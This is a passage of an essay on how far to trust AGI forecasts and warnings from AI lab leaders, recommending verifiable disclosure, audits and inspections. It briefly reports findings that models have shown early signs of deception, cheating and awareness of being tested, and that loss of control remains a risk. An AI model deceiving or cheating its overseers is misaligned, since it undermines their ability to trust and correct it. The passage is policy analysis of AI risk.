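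They expected faster progress on nearer milestones. The median expert thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. These forecasts are more independent of the labs than Amodei's essays, but they may already be out of date. They were made in April and May, and Amodei says progress became drastically faster that summer.

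Another useful check is whether a forecaster revises their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers who expect AGI relatively soon, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. People who only wanted to cause alarm would have had little reason to publish the 2025 change.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the fullest assessment of the dangers, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Governments that attended the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley, England, commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report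 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

The report's findings partly support the early warnings. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the risk of losing control of AI remains as systems get better at working on their own. The article's headline called existing safety practices insufficient. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Since the report's first edition, models had shown early signs of deception, cheating and noticing the situation they were in. This is evidence that some of the mechanisms people feared exist, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. The report also covers deepfakes, jobs and biological weapons, so someone can agree with it without believing that extinction is likely.

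Bengio is a prominent warner himself, and his non-profit benefits when people fear the leading labs. The other contributors and the government nominees have more varied interests, so a shared motive is less likely. It is harder for them to avoid relying on the same evidence, since much of what outsiders know about frontier models starts with tests that the companies ran. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which reviews older work on this problem, notes that experts who draw on a common source add little to what any one of them could say alone. The outside assessments therefore deserve more weight than another speech by a lab leader, but less than one might expect from their long lists of contributors.

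### What policymakers can use

Officials need to know what AI systems can do and which precautions work. They rarely need to decide whether Altman or Amodei is sincere, and the best thing a warner can give them is a reason that other people can check. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) explains why reasons are more useful than opinions alone. In its model, experts report one after another and base their beliefs partly on the same information. A listener who hears only their conclusions can't tell what is new and may count the same fact twice. If the experts also give their reasons, she can set aside what she has already heard.

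Explaining takes effort, so Srinivasan and colleagues have the listener commit in advance to ignoring any report that comes without reasons. Officials could apply a milder version of this rule to lab leaders, giving little weight to a claim that a model is dangerous or safe until the company supplies the tests behind it. Claims of safety should be held to this rule as much as claims of danger, because a company usually profits more directly from being believed when it says a product is safe.

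Disclosure laws can make such evidence harder to fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, where speakers can lie freely, with verifiable disclosure, where they can hide facts but not invent them. Suppose every lab must either publish its result on the same hacking test or admit to withholding it. The lab with the best result will publish. The lab with the next-best result will then publish too, so that nobody assumes it did worse, and officials can reasonably suspect that labs withholding their results did badly. This works only if officials know the test took place, so a law has to specify which tests each lab must run.

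Claims that a company can't safely publish need outside audits. The auditor should have a legal right to the evidence, because an auditor who depends on the company's goodwill may lose access to the most important evidence, as METR did at Anthropic.

Rules should also work no matter who runs the company. OpenAI's board removed Altman and had him back within five days, and SpaceX bought xAI less than three years after Musk announced the company. A rule that relies on a careful chief executive can fail as soon as he leaves, or if having a company to protect changes his mind about what is fair. A more reliable rule specifies a capability, a test for it, an outside judge of the result, and what the company must then do. Altman's 2015 proposal had several of these features, including checkpoints and third-party reviews of code. OpenAI's later opposition to a similar bill doesn't make the proposal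 any worse.

The main objection to all this is that insiders see models months before release and learn of failures that never become public. By the time outsiders can check a warning, it may be too late to act on it, as Musk argued to the governors in 2017. If officials had to ignore every claim they couldn't verify, they would sometimes ignore a true and urgent one.

The objection is right that insiders have private information, but that information did not make the founders' forecasts that named dates reliable, and insiders today disagree with one another. Coxon left Anthropic because he thought the company was acting irresponsibly, while colleagues with similar access stayed. If insiders hold important evidence, the best response is to protect employees who report it and to send in inspectors who can see it in confidence.

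A warning also doesn't have to be very convincing to justify an inspection. In September 2026 Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within a year. If the damage were $200 billion and his warning raised an official's estimate of the chance of such damage by one percentage point, the expected loss would rise by $2 billion, which would pay for many inspections. That increase would not justify shutting down an industry, but officials can leave that decision until they know what the inspectors found.
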